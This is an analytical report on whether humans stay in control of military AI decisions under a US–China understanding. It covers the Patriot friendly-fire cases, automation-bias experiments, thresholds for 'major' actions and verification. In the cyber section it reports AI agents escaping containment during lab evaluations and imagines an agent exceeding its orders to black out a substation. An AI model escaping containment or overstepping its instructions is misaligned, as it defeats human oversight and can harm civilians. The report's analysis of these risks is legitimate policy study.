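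The American side is easier to study, but it has become less open in some ways. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its senior staff from its website. The site had previously named the director of the Maven programme. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons declined in late November to confirm who held that job. Congress and the public now have a harder time working out whom to ask about Maven, though the website would never have shown how officers use it.

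American forces may look more automated than Chinese ones simply because more is known about them, as reporters, courts and Congress have exposed how the United States uses AI in war. China has had no comparable war in which to use these systems, so the lack of Chinese combat use is not evidence of restraint. Impressive broadcasts of the PLA's swarms do not prove that it trusts them enough to let them attack without approval.

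Settings can also differ between units and change within hours. A captain might keep Aegis in a manual mode near busy airline routes and switch it to automatic when intelligence warns of an attack. An accurate report that people were approving every shot could therefore be out of date a day later.

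## Does involving a human mean the human is in control?

If officers approved every strike in a campaign, it would meet the first clause of Bessent's formula, which requires only that humans be "involved" in military decisions. But an observer who confirmed those approvals still wouldn't know how much the officers had decided themselves. One officer might have watched a rocket launcher for an hour before choosing to attack it, while another might have clicked "approve" on 200 proposals from a program like Maven without having time to open the images behind any of them.

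According to Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, thinks the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The second officer's program formally only supports the kill chain, but if the officer approves whatever it proposes, the program controls the choice of targets in practice.

### What "meaningful human control" adds

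Article 36, a British campaign group, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that pressing a fire button whenever a computer indicates a target is not real control. Definitions vary, but advocates generally want the person to have enough information and time to judge the attack, and the power to stop it. Officers must also be able to stop an attack without expecting punishment for the delay.

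Philosophers have proposed a more abstract test with two conditions, summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). "Tracking" means the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. "Tracing" means someone can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. If a commander wants to spare ambulances but the munition can't tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, the attack fails the tracking condition, however carefully the commander approved the launch. Neither condition requires a person to approve each target, so an autonomous weapon could pass the test.

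An officer can also lose control before being asked to approve anything. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes between a commander who sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the computer's top recommendation, and one who never sees the alternatives because software has removed them. The second commander may study the remaining options carefully and still miss the best one. The article mainly blames institutions that reward speed over deliberation.

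### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows how trained people can take part in a decision without controlling it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft's identification system did not respond to the battery's signal, probably because its power supply had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had followed their rules and training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft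 Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew also lacked a full picture of nearby air traffic because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

Commanders then kept launchers on standby to give themselves a second look before firing. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), this failed on 2 April, when radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare them but not to fire. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired as soon as its launcher was ready, and the missile hit a US Navy F-18.

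An Army board recommended a reprimand for that officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thought this unfair. He writes that the military already required "positive human control" over such systems but had never clearly defined it. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

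Patriot worked against the Iraqi ballistic missiles it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, and Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

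The Patriot cases are direct evidence about fully trained soldiers at war, but weaker evidence about how often soldiers trust machines too much. Investigators also blamed the Tornado's faulty equipment, its route and the Patriot computer's overly broad criteria, and accident reports don't count the times crews correctly held fire.

People have also made the opposite mistake, acting against correct data from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but the crew believed an Iranian fighter was diving at them.

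### What experiments show about trusting AI advice

People can rely too much on a machine (automation bias) or reject its advice without good reason (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

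Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. In the researchers' model, people with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for those who knew a little and 16% for those who knew the most. This suggests that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI, but the differences are modest. The advice was also sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake.

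The survey is weak evidence about trained officers. Its participants got about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to want help. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. An officer who knows the aircraft well might therefore be better at resisting bad advice.

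Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These figures appear to include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

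Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The figure seems to include cadets who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right. The cadets' 516 trials are about the number expected if every easier round with AI advice was counted.

The cadets resemble officers more than the general public does, but they were volunteers taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. No commander was waiting for their answers, and no lives depended on them. The researchers cannot prove that military training caused the difference, and they did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning.

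*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting. It tested a replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the researchers behind what is probably the same study reports that participants approved strikes more readily when relying on human intelligence officers than when relying on the software.

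Military personnel who distrust AI advice are unlikely to approve all of it automatically. But their preference for human advice does not show that they can tell good advice from bad. In a real war, they might also become less wary after a program has been right for weeks.

Other experiments have found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemies from civilians in a simulation, and participants usually reversed their decision when a robot disagreed with them at random. But the Australian Army Research Centre found in its simulations that people sometimes ignore AI advice. The results depend heavily on the task, the stakes and what participants know about the software, so there is no single rate of automation bias that a military could use for planning.

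### Ten times as many targets

Reviewers can lose control even if none of them is biased towards machines. Suppose 20 reviewers, each working eight hours a day, receive 320 proposed targets a day, about as many as US forces struck each day in Iran. They have 30 minutes to review each target. If new software sends them 3,200 a day and the staff stays the same size, they have only three minutes for each.

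In 30 minutes a reviewer might compare old and new satellite images, look for schools and hospitals nearby, and question the analyst who found the target. Three minutes might be enough to read a summary. Keeping the original 30 minutes would take 200 reviewers.

Now suppose 5% of the original proposals are wrong and the reviewers catch three-quarters of these. Of 16 wrong proposals a day, four get through. With the new software, only 1% of proposals are wrong, but the hurried reviewers catch just a quarter of these, so 24 of 32 get through. The number of mistaken strikes rises from four to 24 a day, but the share of proposals that lead to one falls from 1.25% to 0.75%, so a commander could truthfully report that the system had become more accurate.

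Staff could divide their time unequally, spending 90 seconds on each of 2,800 apparently simple targets, such as tanks in open desert, and 13.5 minutes on each of the other 400. This is sensible, but it depends on sorting the targets correctly. The school in Minab stood in what analysts had recorded as a military compound, so a similar error could put a school among the targets judged simple.

### Could machines decide better than tired people?

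The best argument for less human review is that the machine may be better at the job. The US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in one planning exercise, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and were about as accurate as people. The Air Force also reports that in a later exercise, people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and evaluators judged 48% of their options viable. The best AI system took under a minute, and evaluators judged 97% of its options viable.

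The comparison somewhat favors the machines because it sets the best system against typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) also noted that planning software in other recent Air Force tests had made subtle errors. Even so, AI has improved quickly, and it is reasonable to expect software to outperform tired staff at many planning tasks. But even a viable plan can target the wrong building, and the exercises did not measure how well officers checked the software's plans, so they provide little evidence about oversight, including by trained officers.

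If a program is more accurate than an officer, overruling it on instinct may make the result worse. A reviewer adds most by knowing something the program does not, such as that a barracks closed last year, and adds little when shown only the same image and a confidence score. Better software can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and her co-authors found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

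Training can help. Hawley recommends giving crews difficult cases and teaching them in which situations the system fails, instead of drilling them in routine procedures. The Army added cases like the 2003 shootdowns to its Patriot training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still happened in tests when events did not follow the script. He also accepts that a mass missile attack may make a high level of automation unavoidable.

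Designers can also make a reviewer's job easier. In the Israeli experiments, features that explained the AI's recommendations made people less averse to the AI and led them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and her co-authors warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system, and recommends that officials review design choices before awarding a contract.

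Commanders could check the whole process by sampling. They could pick 100 of the 3,200 daily proposals at random and give each a full 30-minute review, using 50 of the staff's 160 hours. If 1% of proposals are wrong, a sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing no errors. Over three days of sampling, that chance falls to about 5%. Sampling can therefore reveal a faulty program within days, but it does not protect people near a target that nobody sampled.

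Commanders could also add false targets to the queue and measure how many the reviewers reject, much as airports show baggage screeners images of fake weapons. Commanders would need a reliable way to remove the false targets before anyone attacked them.

### Do any rules cover the quality of the decision?

US rules partly address whether the human is in control. Directive 3000.09 covers information and training, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and normally doesn't apply to software such as Maven.

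The Pentagon's instruction for buying software also has a gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the instruction to an imagined targeting program. The program's manager would have to follow the department's policies on responsible AI, but the instruction has no fixed check, before the main development phase, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible.

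The clearest official text on automation bias is a non-binding international declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It calls for training that helps people understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries, but not China, had endorsed it by October 2024. A May 2025 draft from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons also called for measures against automation bias.

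China's 2022 working paper calls for a recall command, which would let people stop a weapon but would not necessarily give them the information or time to judge when they should. *PLA Daily* contributors have proposed human checkpoints, but China does not appear to have published any rule on what an officer must see, or how much time the officer must have, before approving a strike that software has recommended.

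## Which military decisions would the formula cover that existing doctrine does not?

Bessent's formula could require a person to take part in more military decisions than existing doctrine does, but it does not specify how carefully that person must decide. How many more decisions it would cover depends mostly on the word "major" in its second clause, which neither government appears to have defined.

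Specialists in both countries seem to have published little about the formula itself, but in the months before Shenzhen some argued about where to require human authority.

### What makes a military action "major"?

US joint doctrine defines a "major operation" as a series of battles, strikes or other tactical actions, coordinated in time and place to achieve a strategic or operational goal. Invading an island would qualify, but sinking one destroyer would not. Bessent used nearly the same phrase in his third wording, though he was talking to a business channel and probably didn't have the doctrinal meaning in mind. China's Communist Party reserves "major" military questions for Xi but does not appear to have published a list of them.

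The simplest test would be the amount of force. If the two countries drew the line at 100 weapons, a single missile that sank an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people on board would count as a minor action, while a group of ships firing 100 interceptors at incoming drones would count as a major one.

A test of political effect would handle the carrier better. President Barack Obama's leaked 2012 directive on cyber operations required presidential approval for operations likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. A similar list could define "major", but somebody would have to predict the consequences before acting, and if software made that prediction, it would help determine whether the limit on software applied.

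Crossing a border is easier to observe, but this test would fail in Taiwan, where the two countries are most likely to fight. China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it could say that an invasion had crossed no international border. The test would also miss an attack on a warship in international waters, and cyber operations would meet it constantly.

The risk of escalation is the test that best fits the purpose of the understanding, because both governments want to avoid a war that neither chose. It is also the hardest test to apply, because it depends on what the other side would regard as an attack. In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler ask what would happen if autonomous drone ships from the two countries collided. The collision could start a crisis even though nobody had decided to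 use force.

Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, by members of an unofficial US-China dialogue, sorts government uses of military AI by whether they are intentional and whether they disrupt something or destroy it. Destruction may be a poor threshold for "major", since jamming a warning satellite for ten minutes could look like the start of a nuclear attack, while destroying an empty radar truck might provoke only a protest.

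Governments could avoid some of this guesswork by naming protected targets in advance. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai each proposed such a list in September, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Their lists focus on nuclear command systems and important infrastructure. A list would miss some dangerous targets, but an officer could check it in seconds.

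Jiang also wanted the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they could not use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Specialists have been working on shared definitions for years. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) lists American and Chinese definitions side by side so that each country can see what the other means, but it is unofficial. By October 2025 the two teams had not agreed on a shared glossary, and "meaningful human control" did not appear among the American terms, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). The definition of "major" has not received comparable attention.

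### Seven decisions compared

In the table, an action counts as major if it is very large or likely to provoke armed retaliation, and a human counts as "involved" if they play any real part in the decision.

| Decision | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | US rules | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a war or campaign | A person takes part | AI may not start it alone | The president gives the order | Xi decides major military questions |
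| First strike on the other side's forces | A person takes part | AI may not strike on its own | The president decides, or a commander in self-defence | Xi would probably decide; no public rule found on automatic first shots |
| One strike chosen by targeting software | A person takes part, for instance by approving it | Usually no effect | Doctrine expects an authorised officer to approve the target | PLA authors leave final decisions to people; no public rule found |
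| Swarm attack inside an approved area | The commander's order is enough | Forbidden if the attack is major | Allowed after two senior reviews | The 2022 paper would allow it if people can suspend it |
| Automatic missile defence | Switching it on is enough | Usually no effect | Allowed, with no senior review for supervised local defence | No public rule found |
| Cyber operation against infrastructure | A person takes part | AI may not carry it out alone | Outside Directive 3000.09; approval rules are largely secret | Outside the five-feature ban |
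| Nuclear use | A person takes part | AI may not decide or launch alone | The president decides, with a human in the loop | Human control, under the Lima statement |

The formula would change least at the top of the chain of command. Leaders already decide whether to start wars, and Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* quotes US doctrine that defines nuclear command as the president's exercise of authority. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always come down to political decisions. If so, neither side gives up anything by promising to keep it that way.

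One exception is a conventional strike that a president orders in advance and software launches when it detects an attack. US statutes do not clearly forbid this. Bessent's first clause would allow it because the president would have been "involved", and his third wording probably would too. His second clause would not, because the software would decide on its own that the conditions for war had been met.

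The formula would change almost nothing for a single strike proposed by a program like Maven. Bessent spoke of decisions that AI "makes", and the Pentagon could argue that Maven makes none because an officer approves each strike. Even if the formula did apply, the officer's approval would satisfy it.

Neither answer helps if the program gives the officer false information. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) cites a CNN report from the war with Iran about false AI intelligence on a Chinese ship. A person who acts on such intelligence is fully involved in the decision but may still start a fight by mistake. The formula concerns who decides, so it would not cover the program that described the ship unless describing it counts as a military decision.

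For conventional weapons, the second clause could have the most effect on the first shot between the two countries' forces. Suppose an American uncrewed boat in the South China Sea has a gun that fires automatically at drones while an operator watches from a distance. The Department of Defense directive exempts this gun from senior review without requiring, as it does for crewed ships, that the incoming attack be urgent or overwhelming.

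If the gun shot down a Chinese drone in peacetime, it would use little force but create a serious risk of escalation, possibly to war. Under the second clause, the Navy might have to make the gun wait for a person's approval whenever Chinese forces were nearby, which the directive does not require. The Navy would lose some boats because of the delay, but it might accept that, since nobody is on board.

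Bessent's wordings lead to different results for the swarm. If a commander sends 4,000 drones to open an invasion and lets them choose their own targets, a human has launched the operation, which satisfies the third wording. But AI carries out much of a major action autonomously, which the second clause seems to forbid. The Pentagon's reviews would not single out such an attack, because they do not depend on an attack's size.

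Missile defence can also involve major actions. Trump's planned Golden Dome shield is meant to include orbiting interceptors that hit long-range missiles soon after launch. A solid-fuelled missile may burn for only about three minutes, and the interceptor needs much of that time to reach it, so automatic firing would be tempting. Firing an interceptor at a Chinese missile over China, perhaps during a test flight, would be a major action, whether judged by political effect or by escalation. The directive exempts "local defense" of places and vehicles from senior review. A system that defends a whole country and selects its own targets would probably still need that review, but the reviewers could approve it.

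### A weapon that strikes hours after a person activates it

A commander launches 40 drones at 8 a.m. to search an area for two hours and attack any rocket launchers they find. At 9 a.m. the two governments agree to a ceasefire, but jamming has cut the radio link. If the attacks are spread evenly over the two hours, about 20 of the drones will strike after the ceasefire.

A person was involved in all 40 attacks. But a strike that was routine at 8:30 could restart the war at 9:30, so an action can become major after the last human decision. A rule that classified actions only at launch would not cover such cases.

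The directive partly addresses the problem by requiring weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. It sets no maximum time, so even a two-week attack could comply if the commander wanted it. The directive also incorporates AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways, but the drones that attacked after the ceasefire would be behaving as the commander had intended at 8 a.m.

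The delay is much longer with sea mines. During the Cold War the US Navy deployed CAPTOR, a mine that sat on the seabed, detected submarines by sound and released a homing torpedo at them. A modern version could use AI to recognise a particular class of submarine weeks after a crew laid the mine. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, so such a weapon might not need senior review. Bessent's first clause would cover it if the recognition counts as a decision, though the crew's role in laying the mine might be enough to comply.

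The two countries could exclude such cases by limiting how long an approval lasts. A limit of a few hours would suit drones but effectively ban smart mines. They could instead require that a person be able to cancel the attack at any point before it happens, which is close to the meaning of human control in China's 2022 paper. That would rule out any weapon that loses contact with its operators, including some that the Pentagon's reviewers could approve today.

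### Small engagements that add up to a major one

Suppose the two countries have 64 armed drones and uncrewed boats between them in a strait, all set to defend themselves automatically. Two of them exchange shots, and the number fighting doubles every 30 seconds as others come under fire, so all 64 are fighting after two and a half minutes. If an officer needs five minutes to reach a senior commander, the fighting will have spread to every vehicle before the commander hears about it.

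Someone switched on each vehicle's defences, and no single shot was major. Both governments have therefore kept to the formula if each engagement is a separate decision, even though machines turned one exchange of fire into a battle. But if the whole battle counts as one action, it grew autonomously and both have broken the second clause.

The second interpretation makes more sense for an understanding meant to prevent accidental wars, but engineers can't build it into a weapon without a numerical limit. The vehicles could stop and ask for permission after a set number of shots, or whenever a second vehicle joins in. Either limit would make them easier to destroy, because an enemy who learned it could send one more drone than the defences were allowed to shoot. The limit would therefore have to be secret or apply only in peacetime, when the risk of starting a war matters more than the loss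 of a few boats.

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Chinese texts published by diplomats and officers set such a limit. The US standing rules of engagement come closest because they require a proportionate response, but each of these responses could be proportionate to the shot before it.

Jiang described a similar spiral in cyberspace. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

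### Cyber operations, which Directive 3000.09 excludes

An AI agent that attacks a power grid needs no approval under the directive. China's five-feature ban would not cover it either, because the 2022 paper defines lethality in terms of an explosive charge. Both countries accepted a 2015 United Nations norm against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, but that norm isn't binding and doesn't address whether a person or a program selects the target.

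American cyber operations have other rules. In 2018, Trump replaced Obama's 2012 directive with a secret one that reportedly made it easier for military leaders to approve operations themselves. The defense secretary must by law notify Congress of certain sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. Two broader AI policies are worded widely enough to include cyber tools: the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, under which staff are expected to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and NSPM-11's requirement that AI be controllable. But no public US rule clearly defines which steps of a cyberattack an AI agent may take by itself.

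Sisson proposed that only humans have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, partly because an autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions. The country under attack could then struggle to tell whether the attack had been ordered. Jiang would forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems outright and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

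The danger that an agent will exceed its instructions is real. According to a summary on the CNAS website of a paper by Ben Hayum, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations.

Suppose an officer tells an AI agent to disable an air-defence radar. The radar's network is well protected, so the agent instead shuts down the substation that powers the radar, 200,000 homes and a hospital. On a loose reading, this satisfies Bessent's first clause because a human started the operation. The second clause would forbid the shutdown if the blackout counts as major. Sisson's rule would be clearest if it applied to each new target, because the agent would then have to ask before attacking the substation.

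Requiring approval for every new target would slow a cyber operation, but usually by less than it would slow missile defence. An attacker who has spent months getting into a network can often wait ten minutes for an officer's approval. Automatic defence of a country's own networks has to be faster, and a rule could allow it as long as the software only blocked intruders and did not attack their computers.

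### Does the formula only restate existing practice?

Existing doctrine already mostly covers nuclear weapons and the decision to go to war. It probably covers targeting software and ship defence too, if "involved" is read loosely. Expectations in China seem to have been modest. Before the May summit in Beijing, Chinese analysts expected the presidents to focus on broader matters such as communication channels for military AI risks, according to South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet*. They thought more detailed talks on the 2024 nuclear understanding were also possible.

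Several decisions in the table are exceptions, though. The second clause would make it harder than any published rule does to justify an advance order for software to start a conventional war, an automatic first shot at the other side's forces, or an AI agent's attack on a power station. These are also some of the more likely ways for AI to start a war that neither president wanted.

Existing practice may also be less settled than the governments suggest. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. The Pentagon says people made the final decisions there. The campaign was a major military action by any of the tests, so the two governments might disagree about whether AI's part in it was acceptable.

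Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, suggested two weeks before Shenzhen that the two countries' AI dialogue and incident channel were best judged as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. By that standard, restating existing practice can be useful, because an American commander does not know what the PLA's practice is. But a restatement helps only if it is specific, and that commander would learn very little from "humans should always be involved" about when a Chinese drone might fire.

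Measured against public rules, the formula requires at least as much of China as of the United States, because the United States has published far more of its own rules than the PLA has. The wording therefore gives little support to the objection Stokes and Remler expected from sceptics, that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China.

### Is the broad wording stricter than US policy?

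If "involved" meant that a person must approve each decision, the first clause would be far stricter than US policy. It would forbid automatic fire from the Phalanx gun, as well as the munition that searches for launchers, which Directive 3000.09 allows after review. China would have to give up the automatic mode on its own ship guns. Neither navy would agree to these limits, and Bessent gave no sign that Trump had agreed to them.

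On the loose reading, Bessent's first clause would cover cyber agents, smart mines and planning software, which the Pentagon's directive normally does not. But it would require only that someone take part, whereas the directive also sets conditions for testing, training and approval, so a weapon could easily satisfy the clause and still fail the Pentagon's review.

The Pentagon could therefore comply with the broad wording without changing its standard for weapons. The larger gap is in cyber operations, where the Pentagon could publish a rule on which targets an AI agent may attack without approval. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little even about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so it may prefer to keep any such rule secret.

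## Could either government tell whether the other was keeping to the formula?

Neither government could usually tell, because almost nothing outside the weapon's software and the command post shows whether an officer approved a strike. The two governments could still check how each other's uncrewed craft behave and exchange information about rules and accidents. They already hold military talks where they could do this, but those talks do not appear to have covered AI.

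### Why missiles are easier to check than approvals

New START, a US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. While it was working fully, each government gave the other a list of these weapons with identification numbers, and could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Each could also use satellites to look for new silos, which take months to build.

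Nothing comparable exists for human approval. The drone that draws a box around a rocket launcher waits for a soldier to tap the screen, but a technician could remove that wait the day after inspectors observed it. If each software update took five minutes, 50 technicians could convert 10,000 drones in about 17 hours without building anything a satellite could photograph.

Inspectors could try to check the software with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a program and changes if anyone alters the program. A matching hash would show that the drone had the agreed program during the inspection, but the crew could load another one afterwards. The hash would also mean little unless the inspectors had studied the program first, and neither military would allow that, because its rival would learn how to fool the drone.

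Combat would provide some evidence. If a drone finds and hits a moving vehicle while jamming cuts all its radio links, almost certainly nobody approved that target. But radio traffic before a strike doesn't prove that somebody approved the target, since the signal might carry only video.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that militaries keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and give an international body a hash of it. In a dispute, the body could ask for the record and confirm that nobody had changed it. This would help investigate an accident, but a government that planned to cheat could record a false approval from the start. Even an accurate record of an approval would not show whether the operator had time to judge the target.

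The second clause also leaves "major" undefined, so the two governments could agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether it broke the understanding.

### What the two militaries could exchange

Chinese and American specialists have discussed these problems for years. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. The Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao writes in the same publication that verification problems and a lack of trust make the two countries unlikely to be open about their most sensitive weapons soon. Sun would rather build on principles they already share than rush into substantive military talks.

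In May, Stokes and Remler of CNAS proposed that experts work out in concrete terms what human control of nuclear weapons requires, and that the two governments extend their talks to conventional weapons. They thought such exchanges could help each side tell an accident with an AI-enabled weapon from a deliberate attack.

Brookings distinguishes measures that make a crisis less likely from those that limit its harm. Bessent's formula belongs to the first group, and most of the practical proposals could serve both purposes.

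The simplest step would be to publish policies. The United States has published Directive 3000.09, and China could publish a summary of its own rules, including who may authorise a weapon to select targets. Each could then disclose which officials sign off on a weapon, what tests it must pass and how many weapons passed review in the past year. Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests in the same Tsinghua collection that the two countries might eventually share some of their testing practices. These disclosures would give each government something to compare with what it sees the other doing, though they would not prove that a unit follows the rules.

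The two militaries agreed in 2014 to notify each other of major military activities. Their notices of exercises could also include where and when uncrewed boats will operate in automatic mode, so that other ships can stay away. Chinese experts have proposed joint or parallel scenario exercises, according to the newsletter *AI Safety China*. In one, officers from both countries might work through a drone collision and compare whom they would call first.

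Qi proposes a short report that either side could send quickly after a real accident. It would give the time window, the affected sector, how confident the sender is about who was responsible, any signs of spoofing, and what the sender has done to stop the problem spreading. After a collision between two uncrewed boats, the American report might read: "Between 02:10 and 02:14, one patrol boat, cause uncertain, possible false satellite-navigation signals, other boats recalled." Qi would keep arguments about blame out of the channel, which should make governments more willing to use it.

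Rules for how uncrewed craft behave near each other would be the easiest to verify, because radar can measure distance and speed. If the rules kept boats at least two nautical miles apart, operators would have about two minutes to prevent a collision after a boat crossed the limit, even if two boats were heading straight for each other, each travelling at 30 knots. The rules could also require each boat to broadcast that it has no crew and give a radio frequency on which a person will answer. If the other navy called and got a prompt answer, it would know that someone was supervising the boat, but not whether that person had to approve its shots.

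### The Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel

The dialogue that the two presidents announced in Washington in September is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, and comes with a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China published nearly identical terms (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

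Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue's first exchange in New York shortly before the summit, as part of their trade talks. China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would continue through the same trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced whether the next exchange, due by November, took place, though officials may have held it privately in Shenzhen.

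Neither government has publicly named a defence official as a participant. The Treasury and a vice premier responsible for trade can discuss commercial models, but they don't command the people who operate armed drones. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, public statements had not specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

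The two governments had not defined an "incident" either. Stan reports that before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. A drone that fired by mistake could qualify, but Bessent has mainly talked about each country's AI models. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". That phrase resembles the formula he reported ten days later, and it may be the best sign that the dialogue could take up military decisions.

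This dialogue seems unlikely to lead to inspections. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An administration with that view would probably resist letting foreign inspectors examine its software.

### Talks between the two militaries

The two militaries meet separately and more regularly. On 2 and 3 November, Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon official who handles China policy, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei in Washington for their annual talks on crisis communication. They agreed that practical ways of communicating were important and discussed adding channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

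From 18 to 20 November, US and Chinese officers met in Shanghai under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement for preventing accidents at sea. They reviewed the past year's compliance with rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). The two countries agreed on those rules in 2014 and wrote them mainly for crews, who can keep a safe distance and explain their intentions by radio. The meetings held under the 1998 agreement are the obvious forum for adding rules on uncrewed craft.

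China's navy described the Shanghai meeting as carrying out an "important consensus" between the presidents. Chinese officials often use this phrase, and the meeting began the day before Trump and Xi met, so the navy's description is not evidence that the officers were applying the Shenzhen understanding.

| Forum | Participants | Latest known meeting | Military AI in public accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
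| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Led by Bessent and He Lifeng | September 2026 | No |
| AI incident channel | Not announced | No opening announced | Unclear, because "incident" is undefined |
| Crisis communication group | Pentagon and PLA officials | 2–3 November 2026 | No |
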